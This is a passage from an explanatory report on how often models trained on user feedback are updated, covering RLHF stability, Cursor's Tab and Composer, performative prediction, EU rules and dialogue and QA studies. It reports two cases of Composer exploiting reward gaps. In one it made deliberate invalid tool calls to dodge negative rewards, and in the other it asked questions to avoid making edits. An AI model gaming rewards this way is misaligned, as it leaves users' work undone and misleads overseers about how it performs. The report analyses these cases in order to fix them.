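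| Updates between synchronisations | Learning rate 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether training collapsed depended on the learning rate $\eta$ multiplied by the synchronisation interval $S$. Every run with $S\eta$ of at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or above collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore roughly halved the largest safe learning rate.

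Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate:

$$t_{\text{collapse}} \approx \frac{3.2 \times 10^{-5}}{\eta}.$$

This makes unstable training easy to mistake for stable training. At an interval of 32, reducing the learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-7}$ only postponed the collapse from update 160 to update 320. Reducing it to $8 \times 10^{-8}$ prevented collapse for the roughly 1,400 updates of the test. Some runs also improved steadily before they failed. The similarity between the directions of consecutive updates might have served as a warning, but it sometimes rose only when the collapse was close.

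The exact match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers could date a collapse only to a synchronisation. At an interval of 32 updates, the earliest date they could record was update 32. They also ran most settings only once. But an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the same pattern at an interval of 16, with collapses at updates 64, 128 and 320, so the inverse relation to the learning rate probably isn't specific to Llama. The constant was twice as large for Qwen, so an operator has to measure it for each model.

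If live feedback behaves similarly, an operator who starts releasing less often can't simply keep training at the same pace on the old version's answers. The operator could take smaller steps, take fewer steps per release, or use an algorithm that works well with old data.

These experiments tested the effect of old answers but not of old judgements, because programs or reward models scored the answers almost immediately. Human judgements can also go out of date. If a new model of router makes last month's advice wrong, reweighting last month's thumbs up will not reveal the error.

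Speed has also become a larger engineering concern as reinforcement learning has grown. In a December 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026), who wrote the RLHF Book, calls reinforcement learning at the frontier mostly "an engineering, stability, and throughput problem". The lecture's main topics include asynchronous systems and off-policy methods.

### Cursor Tab: a new model every two hours

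Feedback from real users can change a deployed model within hours. Cursor, which makes a code editor, gets over 400 million requests a day for its Tab model and can complete a training cycle in 1.5 to 2 hours, or 12 to 16 cycles a day.

Cursor trained the Tab model itself to recognise when to show nothing, so that programmers would see fewer unwanted suggestions. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with the method GitHub Copilot used in 2022. According to an outside analysis, Copilot had a separate small model that scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot hid suggestions that scored below 15%.

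The earlier example reward, 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, teaches the model to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor could raise this threshold to 40% by using rewards of 0.6 and −0.4.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The reward was designed to have this effect, reducing interruptions while keeping most of the suggestions people used.

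These are Cursor's own figures, and they compare a new model with an old one. They don't show how much the two-hour cycle contributed, because Cursor didn't report results for a version trained with the same reward on a weekly schedule.

### Composer: slower feedback on longer tasks

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Cursor published in March 2026.

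Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated programming environments. A simulation can reproduce the computer well, but the person who gives the instructions and judges the result is much harder to simulate, so live training uses real people.

Cursor can update its deployed model from user feedback in about five hours, so users can get several new versions a day. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases the new checkpoint if they show no significant decline.

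Both systems that Cursor calls real-time learn from batches of interactions, so in the terms used here they make very fast periodic updates. Jackson and colleagues write that even with data from the current model, the training signal is so noisy that they need large batches to see progress. A short cycle keeps those batches almost entirely on-policy. Updating this often is practical because Cursor has so many users. The router chatbot, with 200 ratings a day, would collect about 42 in five hours.

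Cursor tested the updated Composer 1.5 against the previous version on live users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small. If 10% of users sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, and the change is relative, about 9.7% would now. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. A course by Daily Dose of Data Science lists kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups as examples of reward signals in Cursor's training, so the test probably measured the model partly on its own training targets. Latency is the time users wait for Composer to respond, so its fall doesn't mean that feedback reached the model sooner.

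Composer's users typically react within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects reactions to come later as its agents take on longer jobs and people check on them only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but more informative, because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. The shortest possible update cycle would also become longer.

Cursor still relies on simulation. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company trained the later Composer 2.5 with reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its agent software.

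### When the reward has a gap

Live training twice taught Composer to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Both cases involved a gap in how Cursor calculated rewards.

Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and some of its calls were invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward.

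Suppose a completed task earns 1 and a failed one −1. If Composer has a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call in effect earns 0 because the example is discarded. Each failed attempt makes a real attempt less likely next time, and some of the lost probability goes to the broken call, which can therefore become more likely without being rewarded directly. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In this illustration they would then earn −1, making a real attempt the better choice again.

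The other gap involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking a question instead of writing any. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share.

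A similar incentive works well in Tab. A model that suggests the next few characters should suggest nothing when its confidence is low, so a reward of 0 for no suggestion is appropriate. But when a programmer has asked for a repair, the reward shouldn't let the model avoid a penalty by doing nothing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits more likely but also harder to get away with. The model can exploit any part of the system that collects and processes feedback. But while a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, real users notice when their work doesn't get done.

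This argument is convincing for failures that users can see, but weaker for those they can't, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, where users approved of bookings that had never happened. Cursor found the problem with questions by monitoring the editing rate. At five hours per cycle, a team that checks such figures once a day may release four or five versions before it notices an exploit, and each version can reinforce the exploit. An operator with a fast cycle therefore needs automatic checks on behaviour that the reward doesn't measure, such as how often the model acts, asks questions or refuses.

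### How often to release when people adapt to the model

A new release can change how people behave as well as the answers they rate. In the card game studied by Suhr and Artzi, for example, players learned to give better instructions. An update that fits how people behaved before its release may therefore fit less well afterwards, because it can change their behaviour.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules for releasing a model in this situation. Greedy deploy releases the model after every training step, and each step uses one new observation. Lazy deploy takes many steps on data from the same released version before releasing the next. Both schedules update the weights after each observation, so they differ only in when the updated model reaches people.

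Suppose the router chatbot tells customers how many minutes a repair will take. Customers who expect a long repair work more slowly, so the actual time depends on the estimate $\theta$:

$$\text{actual time} = 10 + \varepsilon\,\theta + \text{random variation}.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people react to the model. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an estimate of 10 minutes leads to repairs that average 15 minutes. An estimate of 20 minutes leads to repairs that average 20 minutes, so the estimate no longer needs to change. The researchers call a model performatively stable when it fits the data that its own release produces.

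With enough observations between releases, lazy deploy replaces each estimate with the average repair time that estimate caused. The estimates below start from 10 minutes.

| Strength of reaction, $\varepsilon$ | First three new estimates | Stable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11, 11.1, 11.11 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 19, 27.1, 34.4 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 22, 36.4, 53.7 | none; the estimates keep rising |

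Each release multiplies the remaining error by $\varepsilon$. At 0.1, one release removes 90% of it. At 0.9, this takes about 22 releases.

Greedy deploy moves the estimate a little towards each new repair time. If $\theta^*$ is the stable estimate, the average step is

$$\eta\,(10 + \varepsilon\theta - \theta) = \eta\,(1-\varepsilon)(\theta^* - \theta).$$

When people react weakly, $1-\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and greedy deploy behaves almost like ordinary online learning. It gets close to the stable point with fewer observations than lazy deploy, which uses many of them to refine an estimate for behaviour that the next release will change. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the pull towards the stable point is only a tenth as strong as at $\varepsilon = 0$, but repair times still vary randomly by as much. Lazy deploy then tends to do better because it can average out that variation while behaviour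 stays constant.

The general condition for both schedules is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its slope changes when the weights or the data change. In the repair example both equal 1, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 1. Greedy deploy converges faster when $\varepsilon$ is far below the limit, but lazy deploy is usually faster when $\varepsilon$ is close to it. Above the limit, repeated training may never converge, whatever the step size.

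Lazy deploy can also reduce the number of releases. To reduce the average squared error to $\delta$, greedy deploy needs on the order of $1/\delta$ observations and the same number of releases. If lazy deploy collects about $k^2$ observations before its $k$-th new release, it needs roughly $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ releases but $1/\delta^{1.5}$ observations. For $\delta = 0.0001$, ignoring constant factors, lazy deploy needs 100 releases and a million observations, while greedy deploy needs 10,000 of each. An operator with plentiful feedback and expensive testing might well prefer lazy deploy.

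Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also simulated a bank whose loan applicants change their details to get a better credit score. Theory guaranteed convergence for $\varepsilon$ below about 0.01. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, greedy deploy did better than lazy deploy. At $\varepsilon = 100$, far outside the guaranteed range, lazy deploy did much better, and longer gaps between releases improved its results further.

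Lazy deploy is a better guide for models that predict something than for policies trained on their own outputs, so its advice is compatible with the evidence that old data harms RLHF. A measured repair time is a valid observation whichever estimate the customer saw, but a policy gradient becomes biased when the rated answers come from a policy other than the current one.

The theory also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true for large neural networks. A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a chatbot that tells customers repairs take 20 minutes is accurate, but customers would finish sooner if it gave them a lower estimate.

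### The EU rule for systems that keep learning

Models can also influence their future training data in ways that harm people. Suppose a hiring system ranks applicants, recruiters interview only those near the top, and the provider retrains the system on the recruiters' choices. If the system underrates some group, few of its members get interviews, so the new data contain little that could correct the mistake.

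The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. The rule sets no update interval. In the hiring example, updating less often would not be enough to comply, because a quarterly batch would contain the same one-sided data as a daily one.

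Providers don't have to comply yet, because the EU postponed the requirement in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by EU safety law. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

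The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, leaves the wording of Article 15 unchanged, but the Commission may limit the article's requirements for some AI in regulated products if other EU law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the plans providers must make to monitor high-risk systems after release. According to a recital of the Act, this monitoring is key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn. A support chatbot for routers probably isn't high-risk under these rules, but a system that learns which job applicants to interview usually would be.

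## What have dialogue systems shown?

The argument for updating dialogue systems online is that recent input is crucial to their reasoning. In their 2021 survey, Wang and colleagues cite one study for this claim, *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, by Li, Miller and colleagues (2016). They also classify two later chatbots as online, although one retrained only periodically on all its data. None of the three studies shows that a dialogue system needs fast weight updates to use recent input. Only one measured whether more recent feedback was more useful, and the benefit was small.

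### A question-answering bot with simulated teachers

Li and colleagues trained a bot to answer questions, with a program playing the teacher. In one task, the bot read a short story and answered a question about it, such as where Mary was after she went to the hallway and then to the kitchen. In another, it answered questions about films. The teacher confirmed right answers in words but gave a numerical reward for only half of them. After a wrong answer, it supplied the right one.

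The paper compared two main ways of learning from these replies. Reward-based imitation trains the bot only on the answers that earned a reward. Forward prediction needs no rewards because it trains the bot to predict what the teacher will say about its answer.

Predicting the teacher's reply can teach the bot to answer because of how the model makes the prediction. It first gives every candidate answer $a$ a probability $p_a$. It then combines the candidates into a summary:

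$$o = \sum_a p_a\, y_a + p_{\text{given}}\, \beta.$$

Here $y_a$ is a list of numbers that represents answer $a$, and $\beta$ is a learned marker for the answer the bot gave. The bot's choice affects the summary only through the last term. If the model gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.9 and "hallway" a probability of 0.05, the marker has a weight of 0.9 when the bot said "kitchen" and 0.05 when it said "hallway". To predict praise for "kitchen" and a correction for "hallway", the model has to give right answers a high probability. The bot can then use the same probabilities to choose its next answer.

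In these online runs, the bot gave a batch of answers, trained once on that batch, and then gave the next. The researchers varied the batch size and found that it had little effect on accuracy for either method. Exploration mattered more, because reward-based imitation could get stuck on a few answers unless the bot sometimes answered at random.

They then made each batch as large as the whole training set. The model trained on each batch until it stopped improving, and the new version collected the next batch, so the updates were periodic. The table shows accuracy on the story questions after each round.

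| Method | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Forward prediction | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Forward prediction, balanced replies | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Forward prediction, half of answers random | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Both methods combined | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

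Imitation no longer needed random answers. The researchers think this is because an untrained bot collected the first batch, so its answers were already varied enough.

Forward prediction became unstable because the bot was almost always right by the third round, and nearly all the teacher's replies were therefore positive. A model can predict such replies without using the marker, and its answer probabilities then become meaningless. The resulting bot answered badly and received many corrections, which gave the next version a balanced batch to train on, and it recovered. Training equally often on each type of reply prevented these swings, as did answering half the questions at random. When only a quarter of the answers were random, accuracy still fell to 0.26 in one round.

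These results are good evidence that a bot can learn from large batches, with some care, but they don't show whether it needs to learn from recent input, because the teacher drew its questions from a fixed set whose right answers never changed. The bot could also use recent input without updating its weights. It was a memory network, a model that searches a list of sentences before it answers, and the list included the conversation so far. For example, it could change its answer after a new sentence mentioned that Mary had moved.

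### Human teachers and one large batch

For the experiment with people, Li and colleagues chose a large batch because updating after every answer would have meant synchronising all the copies of the bot that were talking to different people. They first trained a bot on 1,000 film questions with known answers. It then answered 10,000 more questions, and crowdworkers commented on its answers in their own words. The workers could see the correct answer, so their feedback was better informed than most customers' would be.

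The researchers also varied the share of these 10,000 examples for which the bot could receive a numerical reward. The table shows accuracy on about 8,000 new questions.

| Method | No rewards | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 0.333 | 0.340 | 0.365 | 0.375 |
| Forward prediction | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Both combined | 0.431 | 0.438 | 0.443 | 0.441 |

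Without any feedback, the bot scored 0.333. A bot that learned from correct answers alone reached 0.429 with 5,000 questions and 0.476 with 10,000. Comments on 10,000 answers therefore raised the score slightly more than 4,000 extra questions with correct answers would have.

The content of the comments mattered more than the number of rewards that came with them. When a program wrote the feedback, the combined method reached an accuracy of at most 0.408 if the replies indicated only whether an answer was right, and 0.494 if they also supplied the right answer. With a mixture of the two, the first 10,000 replies raised accuracy to 0.478. A second 10,000, collected with the improved bot, raised it only to about 0.50.

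### A chatbot that asks what it should have said

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, by Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), applies a similar idea to small talk. After each message from the user, the chatbot estimates the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is above 0.5, the user's message becomes an example for the chatbot to imitate. This works in small talk because both sides play the same role, but a support chatbot shouldn't learn to talk like a customer.

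If the estimate is below 0.5, the chatbot apologises and asks what it should have said instead. The model then learns to predict this feedback as a second task. In a sample of 200 feedback messages, 53% were usable as written. The others described a good reply or listed several options, but the model could still learn from them.

A classifier trained on only 1,000 rated examples estimated satisfaction with an F1 score of 0.84. The alternative, asking for help whenever the chatbot was unsure what to say, scored at most 0.56. Small talk often allows several good replies, so the chatbot's uncertainty is a poor sign that it has made a mistake.

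The researchers collected 60,000 examples of each type from conversations with crowdworkers. The chatbot started with either a small or a large set of conversations between people, and the researchers measured how often it picked the right reply from 20 candidates.

| Added examples | 20,000 human examples | 131,000 human examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
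| 60,000 feedback replies | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

Feedback about mistakes was more valuable than messages from satisfied users. With the small starting set, 20,000 feedback replies raised accuracy to 35.0%, almost as much as 60,000 of those messages did. Training the chatbot on its own apparently successful replies lowered accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%.

Hancock and colleagues retrained this chatbot periodically on all the data collected so far, although the survey describes it as retraining itself continuously. They also tested whether the freshness of feedback mattered. A chatbot trained on 40,000 feedback replies that the original version had collected reached 36.7% accuracy. Another, trained on 20,000 of those replies and 20,000 that a retrained version had collected, reached 37.1%.

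The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than the 1.7-point gain from doubling the older feedback from 20,000 to 40,000 replies. For messages from satisfied users, freshness made no difference. Hancock and colleagues suggest that retraining more often, or updating online, might add more, but they did not test this. The fresher replies helped because they concerned a newer model's mistakes, whereas the survey's argument is about new information from users.

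In this system, a correction had no effect until the chatbot was next retrained. The chatbot's input contained only its own last message and the user's reply. After a correction, it thanked the user, said it would try to remember, and asked for a new topic, starting again with an empty history. A longer history would have let it use the correction immediately.

### Booking cinema tickets

The case for frequent updates is stronger when one mistake in a dialogue leads to another. Suppose a booking system records Sunday when the customer asked for Friday. The customer objects in a way that rarely occurs in the training conversations, so the system is more likely to make a second mistake. In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018) studied this problem with a system that booked cinema tickets. On stored conversations, the system got the film, cinema,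 date, time and number of tickets all correct 84.6% of the time. In new conversations with a simulated customer who used unfamiliar phrases, this fell to 50.5%.

The system then learned in two stages. In the first, the simulated customer corrected the system's record of the booking after every turn. The researchers added these conversations to the training data and updated the model after every 25 conversations. After 500, the system had all the details correct 67.5% of the time.

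In the second stage, the system learned only from the outcome of each conversation. It earned 15 points for a successful booking and lost one for every turn, so an eight-turn conversation scored 7 points if the booking succeeded and -8 if it failed. The model again updated after every 25 conversations, and its success rate rose further. Asking for corrections at every turn, as in the first stage, takes far more effort than asking whether the booking worked, but it was worthwhile because it made the later learning more effective. A system that began with reinforcement learning, without earlier training, still failed almost every time after 10,000 conversations.

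Human judges rated 100 conversations from each version of the system on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.99 for the original to 4.38 after 1,000 corrected conversations and 4.60 after reinforcement learning. But the judges read only conversations with the simulated customer, and no real person taught the system.

Of the three systems, this one best fits the survey's online label, despite its small batches. But Liu and colleagues did not compare batch sizes, and their explanation is that the system needed on-policy data, meaning practice in the situations its own mistakes created. Larger batches could also have provided that practice. Like the question-answering bot, the system could follow the current conversation with fixed weights. A recurrent network updated a numerical summary after every turn, so the system could change the date from Sunday to Friday as soon as the customer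 objected.

### Kinds of feedback and repeated rounds

*Learning New Skills after Deployment*, by Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), compares several kinds of feedback on chatbots that search the internet before they reply. Crowdworkers asked the chatbots for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. They marked each reply as good or bad. For bad replies, they said what was wrong, identified the step that had failed and supplied a better search query, a relevant passage or a better reply. The researchers trained two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different parts of this feedback. The table shows the share of replies that people then rated as good.

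| Feedback used for training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Comments in the user's own words | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good or bad, best method | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies written by users | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to the step, plus good or bad | 47.0% | 59.1% |

DIRECTOR, the best method for good-or-bad feedback, trains the model to score each possible next word as well as predict it. The chatbot can then learn from bad replies to avoid similar wording. Combining DIRECTOR with corrections to each step improved BlenderBot 2 by 13.8 points after a single round of feedback.

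Xu and colleagues then collected a second round of feedback with the retrained chatbots. Training SeeKeR on this feedback raised its score on an automatic measure of word overlap with good replies from 19.0 to 19.5 on familiar tasks and from 20.9 to 21.5 on new ones. The second round had 9,817 training conversations, compared with 5,592 in the first, so the gain may come from having more feedback as well as newer feedback.

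Old feedback may still be useful for training a much larger model. BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion weights, was trained on feedback about models with about 3 billion weights, along with other conversations. People rated 64.8% of its replies as good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B, a general model given only a few examples in its prompt. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the other conversations, but it gives no sign that the feedback was too outdated to help the new model.

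### Training on real conversations

More recent studies use conversations between language models and their ordinary users, who were not paid to teach the models. Most take their data from the WildChat collection, so the human reactions were all recorded before training began.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the fact that a model can often correct itself once it has seen the user's next message. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "yes" and adds a sentence, and the user complains. The method shows the model the complaint along with the original request, and checks how the probability of each token $y_i$ in the original answer changes:

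$$A_i = \log p_{\text{after}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y_i).$$

Both probabilities depend on the request and the tokens already written, but only $p_{\text{after}}$ also depends on the complaint. If the first word of the extra sentence had a probability of 0.60 before the complaint and 0.15 after it, its value is $\log(0.15/0.60)$, or about −1.39, and training makes that word less likely. A token that becomes more likely after the complaint gets a positive value. If the user changes the subject instead of complaining, the values are close to zero and training changes the model little. Because the values come from these probabilities, the method needs no ratings or separate reward model.

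The researchers first used it offline, on about 14,000 logged conversations selected for containing feedback. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data was off-policy. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights improved on all five of the main tests. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. When it was trained on randomly selected conversations instead, that score rose only to 50.7, and its score on difficult mathematics and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Training a smaller Qwen model to imitate the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because older models had written some of those answers.

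An online version updates the model from each follow-up message during the conversation. In a test, another language model played a user who liked short, casual summaries. The updated model's summaries beat the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, the model quickly adapted.

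This is better evidence for online updates than the studies in the survey, because the user's preferences did change. But the model served one consistent simulated user. On a shared support chatbot, an update for a customer who likes short answers would also shorten everyone else's, unless the operator kept separate weights for each customer. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could exploit continual updates to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

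Two other studies turn logged conversations into rewards. *WildReward* extracts 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat and trains a reward model on them. The model improves as the number of different users grows, and it is then used to guide online DPO. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a user's next message to revise unsatisfactory answers. They also train a reward model that considers each user's long-term history, so the same answer can receive different rewards for different users.

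| Work | Source of reactions | When the model learns from them |
|---|---|---|
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, main experiment | Logged real users | After all have arrived |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, personal style | Simulated users | During the interactions |
| *WildReward* | Logged real users | After all have arrived, though the policy writes new answers |
| Jin and colleagues | Logged real users | After all have arrived |
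| Kongsilp | Simulated users | Every night |

Kongsilp's nightly experiments show that a schedule determines little by itself. Small models trained on a shopping task every night for a simulated year. One learned from attempts that had actually succeeded. Its score rose from 15 out of 100 to 64 within two weeks and stayed between 55 and 64 for the rest of the year. Five others judged their own attempts using the user's comments. Their average score peaked at 52 around the sixth day and ended the year at 5. All six followed the same schedule, but the self-judging models increasingly trained on failures. Even the successful models learned something quite narrow, mostly to complete a purchase instead of browsing until they ran out of steps.

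Systems with live users also tend to collect feedback in batches. Meta's chatbots and Cursor's coding models learn from users' reactions, but the companies train and test each new version before releasing it.

### Using recent input without changing the weights

A chatbot can use what customers tell it without any change to its weights. The prompt for its next answer already includes what a customer has just said about a router. If the customer returns a month later, the operator can add a stored note about the router to the new prompt. If one customer's correction should help everyone, the operator can put it in a collection that the chatbot searches before answering.

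Xu and colleagues applied feedback during the same conversations in which they collected it. If a worker supplied a better search query, the chatbot used it on the next turn, and if the worker picked out a relevant passage, the passage went into the chatbot's input. The conversation could then continue properly without waiting for the next retraining.

*Non-Parametric Online Learning from Human Feedback for Neural Machine Translation*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2021), a different group from the survey's, shows how a store of corrections can work in detail. When a translator corrects a sentence, the system saves every word of the corrected version, together with the network's internal representation of the context in which the word appeared. Before it writes each new word, it looks up the eight saved contexts most similar to the current one. The closer a saved context is, the more its word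 counts. The system then mixes the store's suggestions with the model's own:

$$p(\text{word}) = \lambda\, p_{\text{store}}(\text{word}) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}(\text{word}).$$

Suppose a translator has changed "package insert" to "package leaflet". In the next similar sentence, the model gives "insert" a probability of 0.6 and "leaflet" 0.3, while the store gives "leaflet" 0.9 and "insert" 0. With $\lambda = 0.2$, "insert" still wins, by 0.48 to 0.42, and the translator has to correct it again. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "leaflet" wins by 0.60 to 0.30.

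A high $\lambda$ is harmful when the retrieved examples are irrelevant, so the system chooses $\lambda$ separately for every word. It keeps a second store of past cases, which records how close the retrieved contexts were, how many different words they suggested, and whether the first store or the model gave the correct word a higher probability. The system sets $\lambda$ high if the first store did better in most of the similar cases.

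The researchers compared this system with one that updated the model's weights after every corrected sentence. The table gives BLEU scores for German medical documents and the average time to translate a sentence.

| Method | Documents of up to 50 sentences | Documents of 500 to 1,000 sentences | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 43.8 | 40.8 | 270 ms |
| Weight updates after each sentence | 44.0 | 44.7 | 290 ms |
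| Store with fixed $\lambda$ | 43.8 | 44.2 | 325 ms |
| Store with adaptive $\lambda$ | 44.4 | 53.7 | 385 ms |

On long documents, the adaptive store gained 12.9 points and the weight updates gained 3.9. The comparison may understate the gain from weight updates, because the researchers used a very small learning rate and did not report results for larger ones. The corrections were also existing reference translations, not edits people made while working. Still, the result suggests that a system can benefit from recent corrections without changing its weights quickly.

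### What a memory can't do

A memory helps only with cases that resemble something in it. In the translation experiment, the memory helped little on short documents, and it did about as well as the other methods on words appearing for the first time in a document. It was much better on words the translator had already corrected or confirmed. The researchers cleared the memory after each document, but an operator could keep it for similar documents.

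Searching also adds time, about 43% per sentence with the adaptive store, and a bad search can make the output much worse. Across the fixed values of $\lambda$ tested, the average BLEU score ranged from about 43 down to 18. Notes in a prompt have similar drawbacks, since they take up space and the model has to process them again for every answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested a simple form of assistant memory by putting a full description of the simulated user's tastes in the prompt of an otherwise unchanged model. Their model with online updates did as well as this one and sometimes better, which suggests that some preferences are hard to convey in a description. But the model with the description had the right style from its first answer, while the updated model needed dozens of interactions to learn it. A real assistant would have to work out the description from past conversations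 and could get it wrong.

A false correction stored in a shared collection can reach other customers within seconds, faster than in most online training. It is easier to remove, since the operator can delete the entry without retraining, but someone has to notice the error first.

The router chatbot can use the same feedback in both approaches. When a customer reports that a new router has its reset button on the back, the chatbot can use this for the rest of the conversation, and the operator can add it to the shared collection after checking the manual. The conversation also goes into the training log. If the operator finds in the log that the chatbot often gives instructions before asking which router a customer has, the next weekly update can correct this general habit by training the chatbot to ask first.

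## What have question-answering systems shown?

Question answering is a good setting for comparing update schedules because researchers have large collections of questions with known answers. A program can use these answers to generate feedback and to measure the updated model's accuracy.

People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice when a confident answer is wrong. Lawrence and Riezler faced this problem with their map questions, so they had people check simple statements about each database query instead of the final answer.

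Extractive question answering lets users check answers they didn't already know. The system receives a question and a paragraph, and answers by copying a stretch of words, called a span, from the paragraph. Asked what Saladin died from, it might highlight "a fever" in a paragraph about his death, and the user can read the sentence to check. This only establishes that the paragraph supports the answer, so if the paragraph is wrong, the user may approve a false answer.

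### Online and offline learning on the same questions

*Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering* (Gao, Choi and Artzi, 2022) compares offline and online updates. The researchers first trained a small language model on 64, 256 or 1,024 questions with correct answers. The model then answered tens of thousands of new questions, and a program simulated the user's feedback. The program gave an answer a reward of 1 if it began and ended at exactly the right words and −0.1 otherwise, so even an extra "the" counted as a mistake.

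Both versions started from the same weights. The online version updated them after every 40 answers and used each reward once. In the offline version, the starting model answered all the questions, and the researchers then trained it on the whole log three times, using capped importance weights. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

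| Dataset | Correct answers at the start | Starting model | After online learning | After offline learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64 | 18.0 | 81.6 | 78.2 |
| SQuAD | 1,024 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 86.5 |
| HotpotQA | 64 | 24.8 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| HotpotQA | 1,024 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| Natural Questions | 64 | 21.8 | 61.8 | 51.3 |
| Natural Questions | 1,024 | 61.8 | 67.9 | 71.8 |
| NewsQA | 64 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
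| NewsQA | 1,024 | 55.1 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| TriviaQA | 64 | 16.2 | 17.5 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA | 1,024 | 34.2 | 62.1 | 7.5 |
| SearchQA | 64 | 34.4 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| SearchQA | 1,024 | 65.0 | 70.3 | 4.1 |

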